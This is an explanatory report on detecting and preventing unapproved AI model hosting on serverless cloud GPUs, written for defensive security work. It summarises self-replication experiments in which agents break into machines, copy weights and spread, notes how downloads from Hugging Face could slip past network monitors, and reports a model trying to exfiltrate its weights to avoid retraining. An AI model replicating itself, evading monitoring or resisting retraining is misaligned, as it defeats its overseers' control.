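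GPU metrics can also suggest that a model is loaded. Servers such as vLLM reserve most of the GPU memory in advance for the key-value cache, so while a replica waits for a request, the GPU's memory is nearly full but its processor is almost idle. Other machine-learning software reserves memory in the same way, so the model isn't necessarily a language model.

Autoscaling settings on Agent Platform can be a more specific sign. According to Google Cloud, customers can set an endpoint to add replicas based on how full vLLM's cache is or how many requests are waiting in vLLM, with both options in preview. An endpoint with either setting almost certainly hosts a language model, whatever its name.

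SageMaker's NoCapacityInvocationFailures metric, which tracks requests that reach an endpoint scaled to zero, also produces false alarms, because every approved model that scales to zero causes the same failures each time it wakes. The owner can make the metric more useful by comparing the endpoints that produce it with a list of approved models. On Agent Platform, repeated 429 errors may also mean that Google has run out of the right machines and a caller keeps retrying.

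#### Large transfers of weights

A model's weights travel over a network at least once, when someone uploads them, and often again at each cold start. If the lease model starts once a day and its container downloads 16 GB of weights each time, it receives 480 GB in 30 days. Thirty answers of about 500 words would total roughly 90 kilobytes, so the container would receive millions of times more data than it sends, which few ordinary web applications do.

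Cloud Run's metric for received bytes should show this difference when the container downloads the weights itself. If the weights are part of the image, the platform fetches them before the container starts, and the metric probably doesn't count them. The owner can check the image's size in the registry instead.

Backups, video files and training data can exceed 16 GB, so a threshold on volume alone would produce many false alarms at a company that handles them. A job that analyses a large dataset and returns a short summary also receives far more data than it sends. A large transfer to a project that normally moves only a few megabytes is stronger evidence, although researchers dispute how noticeable copying weights is in practice. Data-plane logs on the storage buckets would also record which account read or wrote the files. An owner who can't afford these logs on every bucket could start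 with the buckets that hold valuable weights.

### Finding out which model ran

Logs can show when a container with a GPU ran, but they seldom show which model was in it. In AWS's sample record, the image is called "kmeans", after a method for sorting data into groups, so the name shows what the model does. But an image built on vLLM doesn't identify the model, because the same image can serve hundreds of different ones.

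The container's log may fill this gap. Cloud Run automatically collects whatever the program prints, and vLLM normally prints the model's name or location as it starts. If the log gives only a folder name, the administrator can open the configuration file that usually accompanies the weights, which gives the model's design and size. They can also compare the weight files with published ones by checksum, a short number that is the same for identical files. A model that someone has trained further or compressed won't match, but its configuration file usually still shows which family it came from.

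### Collecting logs from every account and region

These records don't help if they stay in an account that nobody checks. A search of CloudTrail's free event history covers one account and one region, and can filter on only one attribute besides the time. A company that wanted to check 20 regions in each of its 40 accounts would need 800 searches. An organisation-wide trail covering all regions collects the events in one place, and AWS also offers a paid database, CloudTrail Lake, for searching across accounts.

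Google Cloud can route logs from every project in an organisation to one destination. Azure groups subscriptions into management groups, and a setting on the highest group collects many of the events below it. Some services' events don't reach that group, so the company also needs a setting on each subscription. Using both produces duplicate events, which Microsoft considers better than missing some.

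The person searching also needs the right role. On Google Cloud, someone with only the Logs Viewer role can't see Data Access entries in the default storage, even if the company has turned on Data Access logging. An administrator who finds no requests to a model can't conclude that nobody used it without checking their role and whether the log was on at the time.

Google Cloud recommends enabling Data Access logs when possible, but suggests that customers can probably exclude them in development projects to save money. Employees tend to run trials in those projects, so excluding the logs can leave gaps where forgotten models are most likely. An owner who follows the advice should still set an alert for new GPU services there, which needs only the free Admin Activity log.

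## What have real misuse and replication experiments shown?

Human intruders have mined cryptocurrency and run up AI bills in other people's cloud accounts, through services that security teams often overlook, but they weren't hosting models of their own. In separate experiments, AI agents have broken into test machines and set up working language models on them, though researchers had made those machines easy to break into.

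### Cryptocurrency mining without virtual machines

The security company Sysdig named an operation that mined cryptocurrency in AWS accounts AMBERSQUID. Mining earns more the longer it runs, and an intruder who mines in someone else's account keeps the proceeds while the owner pays for the computing. *AWS's Hidden Threat* (Brucato, 2023) reports that the attackers used Amplify, which hosts web applications; Fargate, which runs containers without a server for the customer to manage; and SageMaker. Attackers seldom use these services, so companies often overlook them in security planning.

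According to Brucato, the attackers also never triggered AWS's requirement for approval to use more resources, as they would have if they had only launched large numbers of EC2 virtual machines. This is evidence that a rule aimed at virtual machines can miss other services.

The operation began in May 2022, and the attackers kept creating new accounts to distribute their mining software until March 2023, according to Candid.Technology's *AmberSquid cryptojacking targets lesser-known AWS services*. They then set up a presence on GitHub. The operation lasted at least ten months, though individual victims may have stopped the mining much sooner. Sysdig discovered it through a large-scale analysis, according to SoS-VO's *New AMBERSQUID Cryptojacking Operation Targets Uncommon AWS Services*, and it is unclear whether any owner had already noticed the charges. Cleaning up was harder than usual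 because an owner had to find the miners in each service separately.

Sysdig estimated that AMBERSQUID could cost victims more than $10,000 a day, about 3,100 times the $3.19 daily cost of a 96 GB Cloud Run replica billed for one hour a day. A miner earns money only while it runs, so the person operating it gains nothing from scale to zero. AMBERSQUID is therefore poor evidence about whether an owner would notice a model that costs $3 a day.

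### Stolen access to models that providers already host

In May 2024, Sysdig described intruders who used stolen cloud credentials to reach ten hosted language-model services, a practice it called LLMjacking. They had taken the credentials from a system running a vulnerable version of Laravel, a toolkit for building websites. They planned to sell access to other criminals while the account's owner paid the bill.

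CyberInsider reports that such requests had risen tenfold by July 2024, mostly through Amazon Bedrock, and that costs could exceed $100,000 a day. Most of the prompts were for role-playing conversations. Some users were in sanctioned countries, such as Russia, where large technology companies restrict access to their models.

These intruders didn't have to deploy anything because the provider already had the models running. A stolen key and an ordinary data-plane request were enough. An inventory search would find no new endpoint, so the owner would have to check usage records and the bill.

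| | AMBERSQUID | Stolen model access | Unapproved model at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the owner pays for | Continuous mining | Requests to the provider's models | Occasional GPU time, and any storage |
| New resources in the account? | Yes | Not needed | Yes |
| Cost per day | Over $10,000 | Over $100,000 | About $3 for one billed hour |

LLMjacking also makes it look less likely that an intruder would set up an unapproved endpoint just to get answers from a good model, since calling one the provider already hosts takes less work. Hosting separate weights makes more sense for someone who needs a model the provider doesn't offer, such as a stolen one or one without safety training.

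Both cases were expensive, and both became public through a company that sells cloud-security software. Costly misuse is easier to find and more newsworthy, so these figures probably aren't typical of misuse.

### RepliBench: the skills tested separately

In 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench, a set of tests that measure whether AI agents could copy themselves. The tests cover obtaining resources, copying model weights out of the system that holds them, deploying the weights on another computer, and keeping the copy running.

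Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a pass@10 score above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, according to Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. Pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only 7% of the time on a single attempt still passes 50%:

1 − (1 − 0.07)¹⁰ ≈ 0.52

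A high score therefore doesn't mean the model was reliable. AISI also scored each skill separately, so a model could do well without ever completing a copy. The models it tested had trouble with identity checks and keeping copies running for long periods, according to Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, an Albanian summary of a TechCrunch report.

### Palisade: from break-in to working copy

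Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the whole sequence, from break-in to working copy, in May 2026. Most runs used two containers on a GPU server, one running the agent and the other running a deliberately vulnerable web application. A single prompt told the agent to break into the second container and set up a model there. The researchers counted a run as successful if the new copy answered requests.

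Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, copied themselves. Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they installed Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. The study's most quoted result, 81% for Claude Opus 4.6, therefore measures how well Claude installs another company's model.

| Model | Model installed | Successes without refusals | Successes in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
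| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0 of 50 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |

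The published percentages exclude runs in which the model refused. That is reasonable for measuring ability, since refusals depended on how the researchers worded the task. But excluding them more than doubles the figure for GPT-5.4, which refused in 46 of 82 runs.

There were few runs, but the rise from Opus 4 (95% confidence interval about 2–18%) to Opus 4.6 (about 65–90%) is too large to be chance.

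#### Most of the improvement was in hosting

According to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*, the researchers linked the rise to better hacking and better coding. For the Claude models, hacking explains almost none of it. All three versions took control of the target in nearly every run where they didn't refuse, and the older two usually failed later, while copying the weights or getting the model to run:

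| Stage reached | Opus 4 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the task | 36 | 37 | 36 |
| Took control of the target | 36 | 37 | 35 |
| Copied the weights there | 8 | 32 | 35 |
| Started the serving program | 4 | 26 | 34 |
| Got answers from the copy | 2 | 6 | 29 |

A serverless GPU service does some of this work for its customers. An agent that already had permission to deploy would also not need to break in.

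An earlier experiment is closer to that situation. In 2025, Pan and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-32B direct access to the target machine, and it copied itself in 70% of attempts, as Air and colleagues report. The experiment didn't use a serverless service, so the percentage may not apply to one. But the result suggests that a company should worry more about the permissions it has given an agent than about the agent's hacking skill.

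Some of the models in Palisade's study are small enough to run on the services discussed earlier. At 2 bytes per parameter, Qwen3.6-27B takes 54 GB and fits on Cloud Run's 96 GB card. The version of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B that the Claude and GPT models installed takes about 119 GB, which is too large for that card.

#### Copies that made further copies

The researchers also started Qwen3.6-27B once on a rented virtual machine in Canada and let it continue alone. It copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India, and each copy broke into the next machine. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes in total, and the researchers then stopped the experiment.

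This was a single demonstration, so it doesn't give a success rate. In a separate container test, the agent setting up each copy also had to launch the next attack. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B produced a working copy in 2 of 32 runs.

Palisade also built a simulator that assumes an unlimited supply of vulnerable machines. In it, Claude Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours, doubling the number about every 53 minutes. Palisade calls this an upper limit. Real targets would need suitable GPUs, and Air and colleagues think finding GPU servers that are both reachable and vulnerable is probably the main obstacle outside a laboratory.

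That obstacle is smaller for an agent with access to a cloud account. It could request a GPU through the account instead of searching the internet for one, if the account's quota and the agent's permissions allowed it.

### Anthropic: small models on household devices

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (October 2026), Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman examined whether models could spread without datacentre GPUs. They tested several parts of the problem separately.

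A 9-billion-parameter model set up a model server on eight of nine types of hardware. The team also split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. The split model generated 0.39 tokens per second, so a 500-word answer would take about half an hour.

The researchers tested spreading on eight Google Cloud machines that imitated Android devices. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. But GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, ran on a separate server throughout and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the devices.

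The devices also accepted connections without a password, so the researchers treat the results as an upper bound. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) quotes them as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

Zhou and Freeman found that models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. If small models keep improving at their past rate, the researchers expect them to match GLM-5.2's performance on this test by the end of 2026. Even then, they would have passed only a simplified test on unprotected devices.

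Spreading this way would also be slow. Anthropic estimates that spreading to each new device would take one to two days at about 0.3 tokens per second, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic warns AI could self-replicate on smart TVs, ovens within months* (2026). That is enough time to produce 26,000 to 52,000 tokens. In Palisade's experiments, making a copy took 30 to 60 minutes.

The size of the model needed is more relevant to the owner of a cloud account. GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model to complete the spreading test without help from another model. At half a byte per parameter, its weights take up about 372 GB, which is too much for Cloud Run but below SageMaker's 500 GB limit. So at least one model with this ability could run on a service that stops its GPUs when idle.

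### Would anyone notice 100 GB of weights?

Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity specialist, doubts that Palisade's results would carry over to real companies. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, he compares many of the test environments to "soft jelly" and says that even moderate monitoring could make the outcome look much less alarming. He also argues that an intruder who sent 100 GB across a company's network for each new machine would be noticed.

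Air and colleagues largely accept the criticism of the test environment. Each target had one simple vulnerability, no firewall or intrusion detection, and login details stored where real applications rarely keep them.

The researchers agree that the transfers could be detected in principle, but they give reasons why detection may fail. The agents moved the weights in several ways and configured each copy differently, so there was no fixed pattern to look for. Large transfers are also routine at companies that work with AI models. Finally, making a copy takes at most about an hour, while a 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant found that companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion.

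The ten-day figure is weak support for this argument because it covers intrusions in general, many of which involve much less data. The point about speed is stronger. At one gigabit per second, 119 GB takes about 16 minutes to transfer, so the copy may be complete before anyone reads an alert.

How much a transfer stands out therefore depends on what the company normally moves. According to Nairametrics, Anthropic's proposed defences include monitoring such transfers.

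O'Reilly's objection is weaker for a serverless endpoint, because the weights may never cross the company's own network. In some of Palisade's successful runs, the agents downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public library of models, instead of copying them from the first machine. If a container on Cloud Run did this, the weights would go from Hugging Face to Google's machine, so a monitor on the company's office network would miss the transfer. The service's metric for received bytes should show it.

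### Paying for a server

An AI agent can keep a copy running outside a laboratory only if it has lasting access to a server that someone pays for. Renting a server usually requires a means of payment and sometimes proof of identity. Albeu, following TechCrunch, describes the cost and difficulty of getting servers as major remaining barriers.

These barriers matter most when someone opens a new account. A company's existing account has a payment method and has passed any identity check, so an agent with permission to use it might face neither barrier. The LLMjacking cases show that human intruders already take advantage of this.

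Matthew Gray, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told TechCrunch that unauthorised copying may be more likely in an environment built to run powerful models. He was discussing the internal systems of AI companies, which already have the necessary servers and software. The same reasoning applies to a cloud project that hosts models on GPUs and so already has the quota and permissions.

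### What the evidence supports about AI agents

None of these incidents or experiments involves an AI agent hosting weights on a serverless GPU endpoint without authorisation. In May 2026, O'Reilly said he knew of no malware outside a laboratory that had copied itself along with a local language model.

AI agents have since broken into real organisations. Nairametrics reports that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had compromised the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations, after a configuration error. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation the same month. These incidents involved breaking into systems, not hosting a model. Albeu reports that engineers have so far contained such incidents by shutting the models down.

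The experiments are evidence that some agents could set up an endpoint if told to, but much weaker evidence that an agent would do so unprompted. In Palisade's study, the prompt gave the agent its goal, and Air and colleagues say they measured capability, not whether a model seeks to copy itself.

Other research on that question gives mixed results. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, who gave agents access to a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that runs containers. More than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves under operational pressure. This experiment is probably the closest to cloud hosting, because the agents already had access to a system for deploying software.

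Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developers would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model tried to copy its weights out in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. AISI, by contrast, reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even though scores on its measure of replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The behaviour seems to depend heavily on the situation and to occur seldom in ordinary use.

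Experts who spoke to Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more concerned about criminals using AI agents to automate known hacking techniques than about AI acting on its own. The two could look much the same in an account owner's logs, since both might use a stolen key.

There is even less evidence on whether such an endpoint would stay hidden. Palisade and Anthropic measured whether agents could install a model, but not how long a defender would take to find it. The human intruders ran up thousands of dollars a day in costs, so their cases don't show whether an owner would notice a model that runs for a few minutes at a time. A cheap endpoint is also less likely to be discovered and reported than an expensive one, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none exist.

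## How can unapproved hosting be prevented or limited?

An owner can block most unapproved hosting by controlling who may deploy a model and on what hardware. Intruders, AI agents and forgetful employees can do only what their credentials allow. Other controls, such as spending caps, mostly limit the cost or lifetime of an endpoint that already exists.

### Why a rule on virtual machines isn't enough

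Cloud permissions apply to named actions. A company that uses AWS can restrict these actions for everyone in its accounts with a service control policy (SCP), whatever their own permissions allow. AWS's *Example SCPs for Amazon Elastic Compute Cloud (Amazon EC2)* names actions such as RunInstances, which launches a virtual machine. Banning RunInstances doesn't prevent someone from deploying a model on SageMaker, because that deployment uses CreateEndpoint instead, and AWS then starts machines that it operates itself.

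Some managed services depend on the banned action. According to AWS's *How do I allow EKS Auto Mode, ECS Managed Instances, and Lambda*, a restriction on EC2 launches can stop all three services from getting machines. An owner can't tell from the word "managed" whether a rule covers a service, so it is safer to test each one with a harmless deployment.

### Organisation-wide rules on services, regions and GPUs

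The simplest rule forbids services that nobody uses. AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* recommends checking when the people and programs in each account last tried to use a service. If nobody has used SageMaker for a year, banning it should disrupt little. AMBERSQUID's miners used services that companies tend to overlook, which is a good reason to ban unused services first. SCPs don't apply to the organisation's management account, so companies should keep models and other workloads out of it.

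Restricting which regions can be used leaves fewer places to deploy a model and fewer to search for one. AWS's *General examples* includes a policy that denies most actions outside the European Union, with exceptions for services that aren't tied to one region. On Cloud Run, a project could receive up to 27 GPUs automatically if someone deployed each GPU type in every region open to all customers. Limiting the project to the Netherlands would reduce the maximum to six.

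A company that needs hosted models can still restrict the hardware they run on. According to AWS, a rule on SageMaker can list the machine types that an endpoint configuration may use. AWS Labs' *Endpoint Instance Constraint Policy* does this for users of MLSpace, a shared workspace for machine-learning teams. The rule should also cover notebooks, training jobs and clusters, which can also use GPUs and could run a model server while they are running.

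A ban on creating SageMaker endpoints doesn't stop users from adding new models to existing endpoints, because adding an inference component is a separate action. AWS lets customers restrict that action to named models.

Bedrock needs a different rule because the customer doesn't choose the hardware. One policy in AWS's *Example SCPs for Amazon Bedrock* blocks the DeepSeek models in AWS's own catalogue. It probably wouldn't block DeepSeek weights a customer has imported, since AWS identifies imported models separately. An owner who wants to prevent such imports should deny the import action.

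#### Google's custom constraints

Google Cloud customers can write custom constraints, which are conditions that a resource must meet before Google accepts it. Google Cloud's *Manage custom constraints for projects* says these constraints can test most settings of Cloud Run services, jobs and worker pools. Each constraint covers only one of these resource types, so banning GPUs in all of them takes three constraints. Custom constraints are free, and an administrator can run one in a trial mode before enforcing it.

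The guide has no GPU example, but one of its examples caps a container's memory. The GPU setting is in the same part of the definition, so a similar condition should be able to refuse any container with a GPU. This is better than relying on the memory cap, because Google's sample, as written, appears to compare the memory figures as text. That would put "16Gi" before "8Gi" because 1 comes before 8, so an 8 GiB cap might allow 16 GiB, which is enough for a service with an L4.

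Google Cloud's *建立自訂機構政策限制*, a Chinese-language guide, lists the Agent Platform settings that a constraint can test, including the GPU type and number, the model and the minimum number of replicas. A company could forbid scale to zero by requiring at least one replica. Every model would then run up a conspicuous charge, but the company would pay for a lot of idle GPUs. Requiring access logging, which is also on the list, costs much less.

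New constraints on Agent Platform don't affect existing endpoints unless someone changes a setting from an allowed value to a forbidden one. The owner should therefore search for existing endpoints when introducing a constraint.

#### Exceptions and lost time

These rules also block people with good reasons to deploy a model. AWS warns that developers waste time troubleshooting actions blocked by a rule they haven't been told about. On Google Cloud, the administrator writes a description that appears in the error message and can explain how to request an exception. Google's rules can also depend on a tag, so a company can ban GPUs generally but permit them in projects tagged for research.

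### An agent that updates one website

Suppose the law firm has an AI agent that repairs its website when a deployment fails. The website runs on Cloud Run, and the agent needs to update only that service. It doesn't need to create an endpoint, add a GPU or use an image from an unfamiliar registry.

| Right the agent doesn't need | Cloud Run | SageMaker | Azure Container Apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create an endpoint | Separate permission | Separate permission | Same permission as updating, but can be limited to one app |
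| Add a GPU | Included in updating | Can be restricted in the endpoint configuration | Separate if the app's environment has no GPU profile |
| Change the image source | Included in updating | Requires permission to create a model | Included in updating |

Google Cloud's *Cloud Run roles and permissions* lists separate permissions for creating and updating a service. The Cloud Run Developer role includes both, but if an administrator grants it only on the website's service, the agent can't create another service in the project. The role also includes permissions whose names suggest root access to running containers, so a custom role with only the permissions needed for an update would be safer.

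The permission to update a Google Cloud Run service is still too broad, because an ordinary update can add a GPU or change the image. Cloud Run has no separate permission for either change, so the firm needs two custom constraints, one that blocks GPUs and one that allows only approved image sources.

Google's guide is inconsistent about whether constraints apply to updates. Its set-up instructions say that a constraint can check only the creation of a resource, but all its Cloud Run examples check updates too. The examples are probably right, because they are written for Cloud Run and the instructions look like general text. If the instructions are right, a constraint would not stop the agent, which only makes updates. The firm can find out by creating a service without a GPU in a test project and then trying to add one.

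The agent also needs permission to act as the website's service identity. The administrator should limit this permission to that identity. Otherwise the agent might be able to deploy a revision under another identity that can read the firm's stored weights.

If constraints don't work for a particular setting, the firm can put a deployment program between the agent and the cloud. The agent proposes a change, and the program applies it only if the GPU and image source stay the same. Someone has to maintain this program, and unusual repairs will have to wait for a person.

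#### The same limits on AWS and Azure

On SageMaker, creating a model, an endpoint configuration and an endpoint are three separate actions. The model entry specifies the container image and the weights, but AWS lists no condition that restricts the source of either. The owner can instead let a small team create models and let everyone else deploy only the models that team created. An agent that repairs a website on AWS probably needs no SageMaker permissions.

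Azure uses one permission for both creating and updating a container app, so the administrator should grant it only on the single app. If the app's environment already has a GPU workload profile, an agent that can update the app may be able to move it to that profile. The firm could avoid this by keeping its website in an older "Consumption-only" environment, where Microsoft doesn't support serverless GPUs. It could also use an ordinary environment with no GPU profile, provided the agent can't change the environment. Azure Policy can probably restrict container image sources.

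#### Telling an agent's calls from a person's

An employee's agent often uses the employee's own credentials, so a rule based on identity treats the two alike. AWS partly solves this by marking requests that come through its Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, which give language models a standard way to use software tools. A rule can refuse marked requests, so an employee could create an endpoint configuration but an agent connecting through these servers could not.

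An agent that calls AWS directly with an access key gets no such mark, so the mark is useful as a second layer. Giving the agent its own role with few permissions is the stronger control.

Customers also need to retest these rules. AWS changed how the servers check permissions, and some older rules that blocked agents no longer have any effect. A company that hasn't retested such a rule might believe its agents are still blocked.

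### Controls on quota, software and weights

#### GPU quota

A GPU quota of zero stops any deployment that needs a GPU, whoever attempts it. It has no downside in a project that doesn't use GPUs, but a team that later needs one has to wait for a quota increase.

On Cloud Run, an owner can't rely on a quota that happens to be zero, because Google Cloud automatically grants quota at the first deployment. The owner should explicitly lower the limit, if Google allows it for that card, and then test whether a first deployment still triggers the grant. A constraint against GPUs is safer because it doesn't depend on how Google treats a lowered limit.

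Anyone who can create projects may be able to get a new grant in each one, so a company should also restrict who can create projects.

#### Approved image sources

A company can require every container image to come from its own registry. An employee then can't deploy a ready-made model server from the internet until someone adds it to the registry. One of Google Cloud's sample constraints checks the beginning of an image's address, but it requires only one container in the service to match. A rule for approved sources should require all of them to. Another sample requires Binary Authorization, a Google feature that checks images against the company's policy before they run.

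Allowing only approved container images controls the software but not necessarily the model, since an approved vLLM image can serve weights downloaded from Hugging Face. On SageMaker, the company can also require network isolation, which prevents a container from making outside connections. The weights must then be in the image or in storage that SageMaker reads for the container. Isolation also prevents legitimate servers from calling outside services.

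The registry also creates work for whoever approves images. If approval takes two weeks, employees have a strong incentive to use a personal account with a specialist host, where the company has no controls.

#### Restricted reading of weights

Usually only a few users and services need to read stored weights, such as the team that trained the model and the service identity that runs it. Removing everyone else's access makes a valuable model harder to copy. It does not stop anyone from bringing in public weights, so it protects the company's models more than its GPU budget.

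Besides storage permissions, a SageMaker permission can also give someone access to weights. It lets them create temporary download links for the model files in a SageMaker hub, which is a catalogue of models. AWS classifies it as a read permission, so an administrator who grants all read permissions might include it without realising. A review of who can read weights should cover this permission as well as the storage buckets.

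### Labels and expiry dates

With an ownership label, an investigator knows whom to ask about an endpoint. AWS's *Governance and control* contains a rule that blocks a new SageMaker endpoint unless it has a required tag. Adding the tag takes an employee a few seconds and solves a common problem, since many unexplained endpoints are just undocumented. But an intruder or an agent can enter any name, so the company should compare the label with the identity in the creation log. It should also limit who can remove tags.

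Google's custom constraints can't check labels on Cloud Run, so the company needs to add labels through its deployment software or look for unlabelled services afterwards. Google Cloud also has tags, which are separate from labels. According to Google Cloud's list of roles, the Cloud Run Admin role can attach a tag to a service, but the Developer role can't. An administrator could therefore use a tag to mark approved services, and developers couldn't add it themselves.

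Expiry dates can remove forgotten endpoints. Agent Platform removes idle models after about a month. On other platforms, a company could schedule a program to email the owner of any endpoint that has had no real requests for 30 days, and delete the endpoint two weeks later if nobody renews it.

Deleting idle endpoints risks removing useful ones. A model that prepares quarterly reports may be idle for almost three months, and Ant Group kept many of its unused services deployed on purpose. Each approved endpoint should therefore have its own expiry date. Health checks shouldn't count as use, or a forgotten endpoint that receives them would never expire.

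Deleting an endpoint may leave the model behind. AWS says that deleting a SageMaker model entry doesn't delete the weights, the code or the role the container used. Anyone with the right permissions could deploy the same files again, so a full clean-up has to include them. An owner who suspects an intruder should save the definition, image and logs before deleting anything.

### Enforced spending caps

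Google Cloud's monthly spend caps can pause one service in one project, instead of only sending emails. They cover Cloud Run, Cloud Run functions, Agent Platform and the Gemini API, but aren't available to customers who buy through a reseller. Google Cloud announced the caps as a public preview, but its guide doesn't label them that way, so they may now be generally available. A company should confirm this before relying on them.

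Google Cloud says that when a project reaches its Cloud Run cap, all its services return errors, its jobs fail and its worker pools stop. If the law firm's website is in the same project as an unapproved model, the model could use up the cap and take the website offline. The firm can avoid this by keeping GPU work and public websites in separate projects, each with its own cap.

A cap can't guarantee a maximum bill. Google lets requests in progress finish and charges for any use before the pause takes effect. It estimates costs quickly for some services and waits for the actual figures for others. The guide doesn't specify which method applies to Cloud Run. If the figures took a day to arrive, three 96 GB replicas could exceed a $10 cap in about an hour and keep running until the next day.

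A cap also does not remove the endpoint. Suppose the project's only Cloud Run use is an unapproved 96 GB model that gets one question a day and runs for eleven minutes each time. It costs about 58 cents a day and reaches a $10 cap after 17 or 18 days. On the first of the next month, Google lifts the cap and the model works again. The owner should use the pause to find out what caused the spending.

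Someone with permission to configure caps can also lift one early. The cap then won't stop the service again that month unless someone raises its amount. Moving a project to another billing account deletes its caps. People and agents that deploy models therefore shouldn't be able to lift caps or move projects between billing accounts.

A harsher option is a program that switches off billing for the whole project when a budget alert arrives. This also stops the project's other paid services, and Google Cloud's *Disable billing usage with notifications* warns that it doesn't guarantee that spending will stay within the budget. It makes sense for a test project that contains nothing important, but rarely for one with customers.

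### Comparing the inventory, the bill and the creation logs

No single record is complete, so a company should regularly compare the inventory, the bill and the creation logs with its list of approved endpoints. AWS and Azure delete their default logs after 90 days, so a monthly check leaves plenty of time to review them.

The approved list should give each endpoint's full identifier, service, region, GPU type, owner and expiry date. The full identifier is needed because two projects can use the same endpoint name. The log search should include updates to existing endpoints as well as new ones.

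| Found in | Missing from | Likely explanations | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Approved list | Unapproved endpoint, or a gap in the list | Find the creator in the log and ask them |
| Approved list | Inventory | Deleted endpoint, or incomplete inventory | Check the service's own list, then correct the approved list |
| Inventory | Bill | No use this month, or a late charge | Check request counts |
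| Bill | Inventory | Endpoint deleted after use, or incomplete inventory | Look for a deletion in the log |
| Inventory | Creation logs | Old endpoint, or logs missing for that account or region | Check the creation date and log coverage |
| Creation logs | Inventory | Deployment failed, or someone deleted the endpoint | Look for an error or a deletion |
| Bill | Creation logs | Old endpoint, or missing logs | Search earlier logs |
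| Creation logs | Bill | Endpoint never ran, or a late charge | Check again next month |
| Bill | Approved list | Unapproved use, or a charge that doesn't name its endpoint | Match the project, region and GPU type |
| Approved list | Bill | Approved endpoint not used | Ask whether anyone still needs it |
| Creation logs | Approved list | Deployment without approval | Contact the person or team that deployed it |
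| Approved list | Creation logs | Approved but not yet deployed, or deployed long ago | Check the inventory |

The first mismatch in the table is worth investigating even if the endpoint has never run. A charge without an inventory entry may be more urgent, because someone may have deployed a model, used it and deleted it between two checks. An endpoint in the inventory with no charge is usually harmless if it is on the approved list.

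In a project with many legitimate GPUs, the company can still use the bill by comparing hours instead of looking for a new line item. Suppose the approved endpoints' own metrics show 7,200 GPU hours in a month and the bill shows 7,230. The extra 30 hours could come from an unapproved model used for an hour a day, or from a difference in how the two records count start-up time. The company should therefore find out how large the gap normally is.

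According to AWS's *API permissions reference*, permission to list SageMaker endpoints can't be limited to only some of them, so anyone who has it can see every endpoint in the account. This makes the inventory more reliable. To protect that reliability, the program that makes the comparison should have read-only access, ideally from an account that ordinary developers can't change.

Small companies may not need all of this. A firm with two approved models could list its GPU services once a month and read the bill by hand. A company with thousands of endpoints needs software for the comparison, and investigating false alarms will probably cost more than running the software.

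### What cloud providers can do

A provider knows which account each GPU is assigned to, including at the moment a model wakes, so it can see activity across thousands of customers that no single owner can. But it doesn't have each customer's list of approved models, and a legitimate lease model and an unapproved copy could use the same image, hardware and amount of GPU time.

A provider would learn more by looking inside the container, but lawyers' questions to the lease model may contain confidential client documents. The firm chose its provider partly because the provider promised that its staff wouldn't read them. Contracts and data-protection law can also restrict such access. Inspection costs money too, and customers with sensitive data might leave a provider that did it routinely.

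Providers can act on some signs without reading customer data. AWS, for example, looks for its customers' access keys in public code and restricts what an exposed key can do. Cloud companies also look for cryptocurrency mining and may suspend the accounts involved. Mining keeps processors busy for long periods, so methods that detect it would probably miss a model that answers one question a day.

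Default settings may limit unapproved hosting more effectively than surveillance. A provider could set GPU quota to zero for every new project, or notify the account's owner the first time anyone uses a GPU. Neither requires access to prompts or weights. Microsoft already makes some customers request GPU quota, which gives its staff a chance to ask questions. Google grants quota automatically, which is more convenient for developers who want to try a model quickly. A provider that does this would have to weigh lost sales against less unapproved hosting before changing its default.

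If developers supplied checksums of their stolen models, a provider could also check stored files against them. This would be less intrusive than reading prompts, but it would miss modified copies and would not help with public weights, which anyone may lawfully possess.

### Identity checks for cloud customers

Google Cloud requires customers to enable billing on a project before they can deploy a GPU service, but this is a weaker check than the identity checks banks perform. A stolen card or a front company may be enough to pass it.

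In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and keep records such as names, addresses and payment details. Providers and resellers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Providers with an adequate programme for deterring abuse could have applied for an exemption from the identity requirements.

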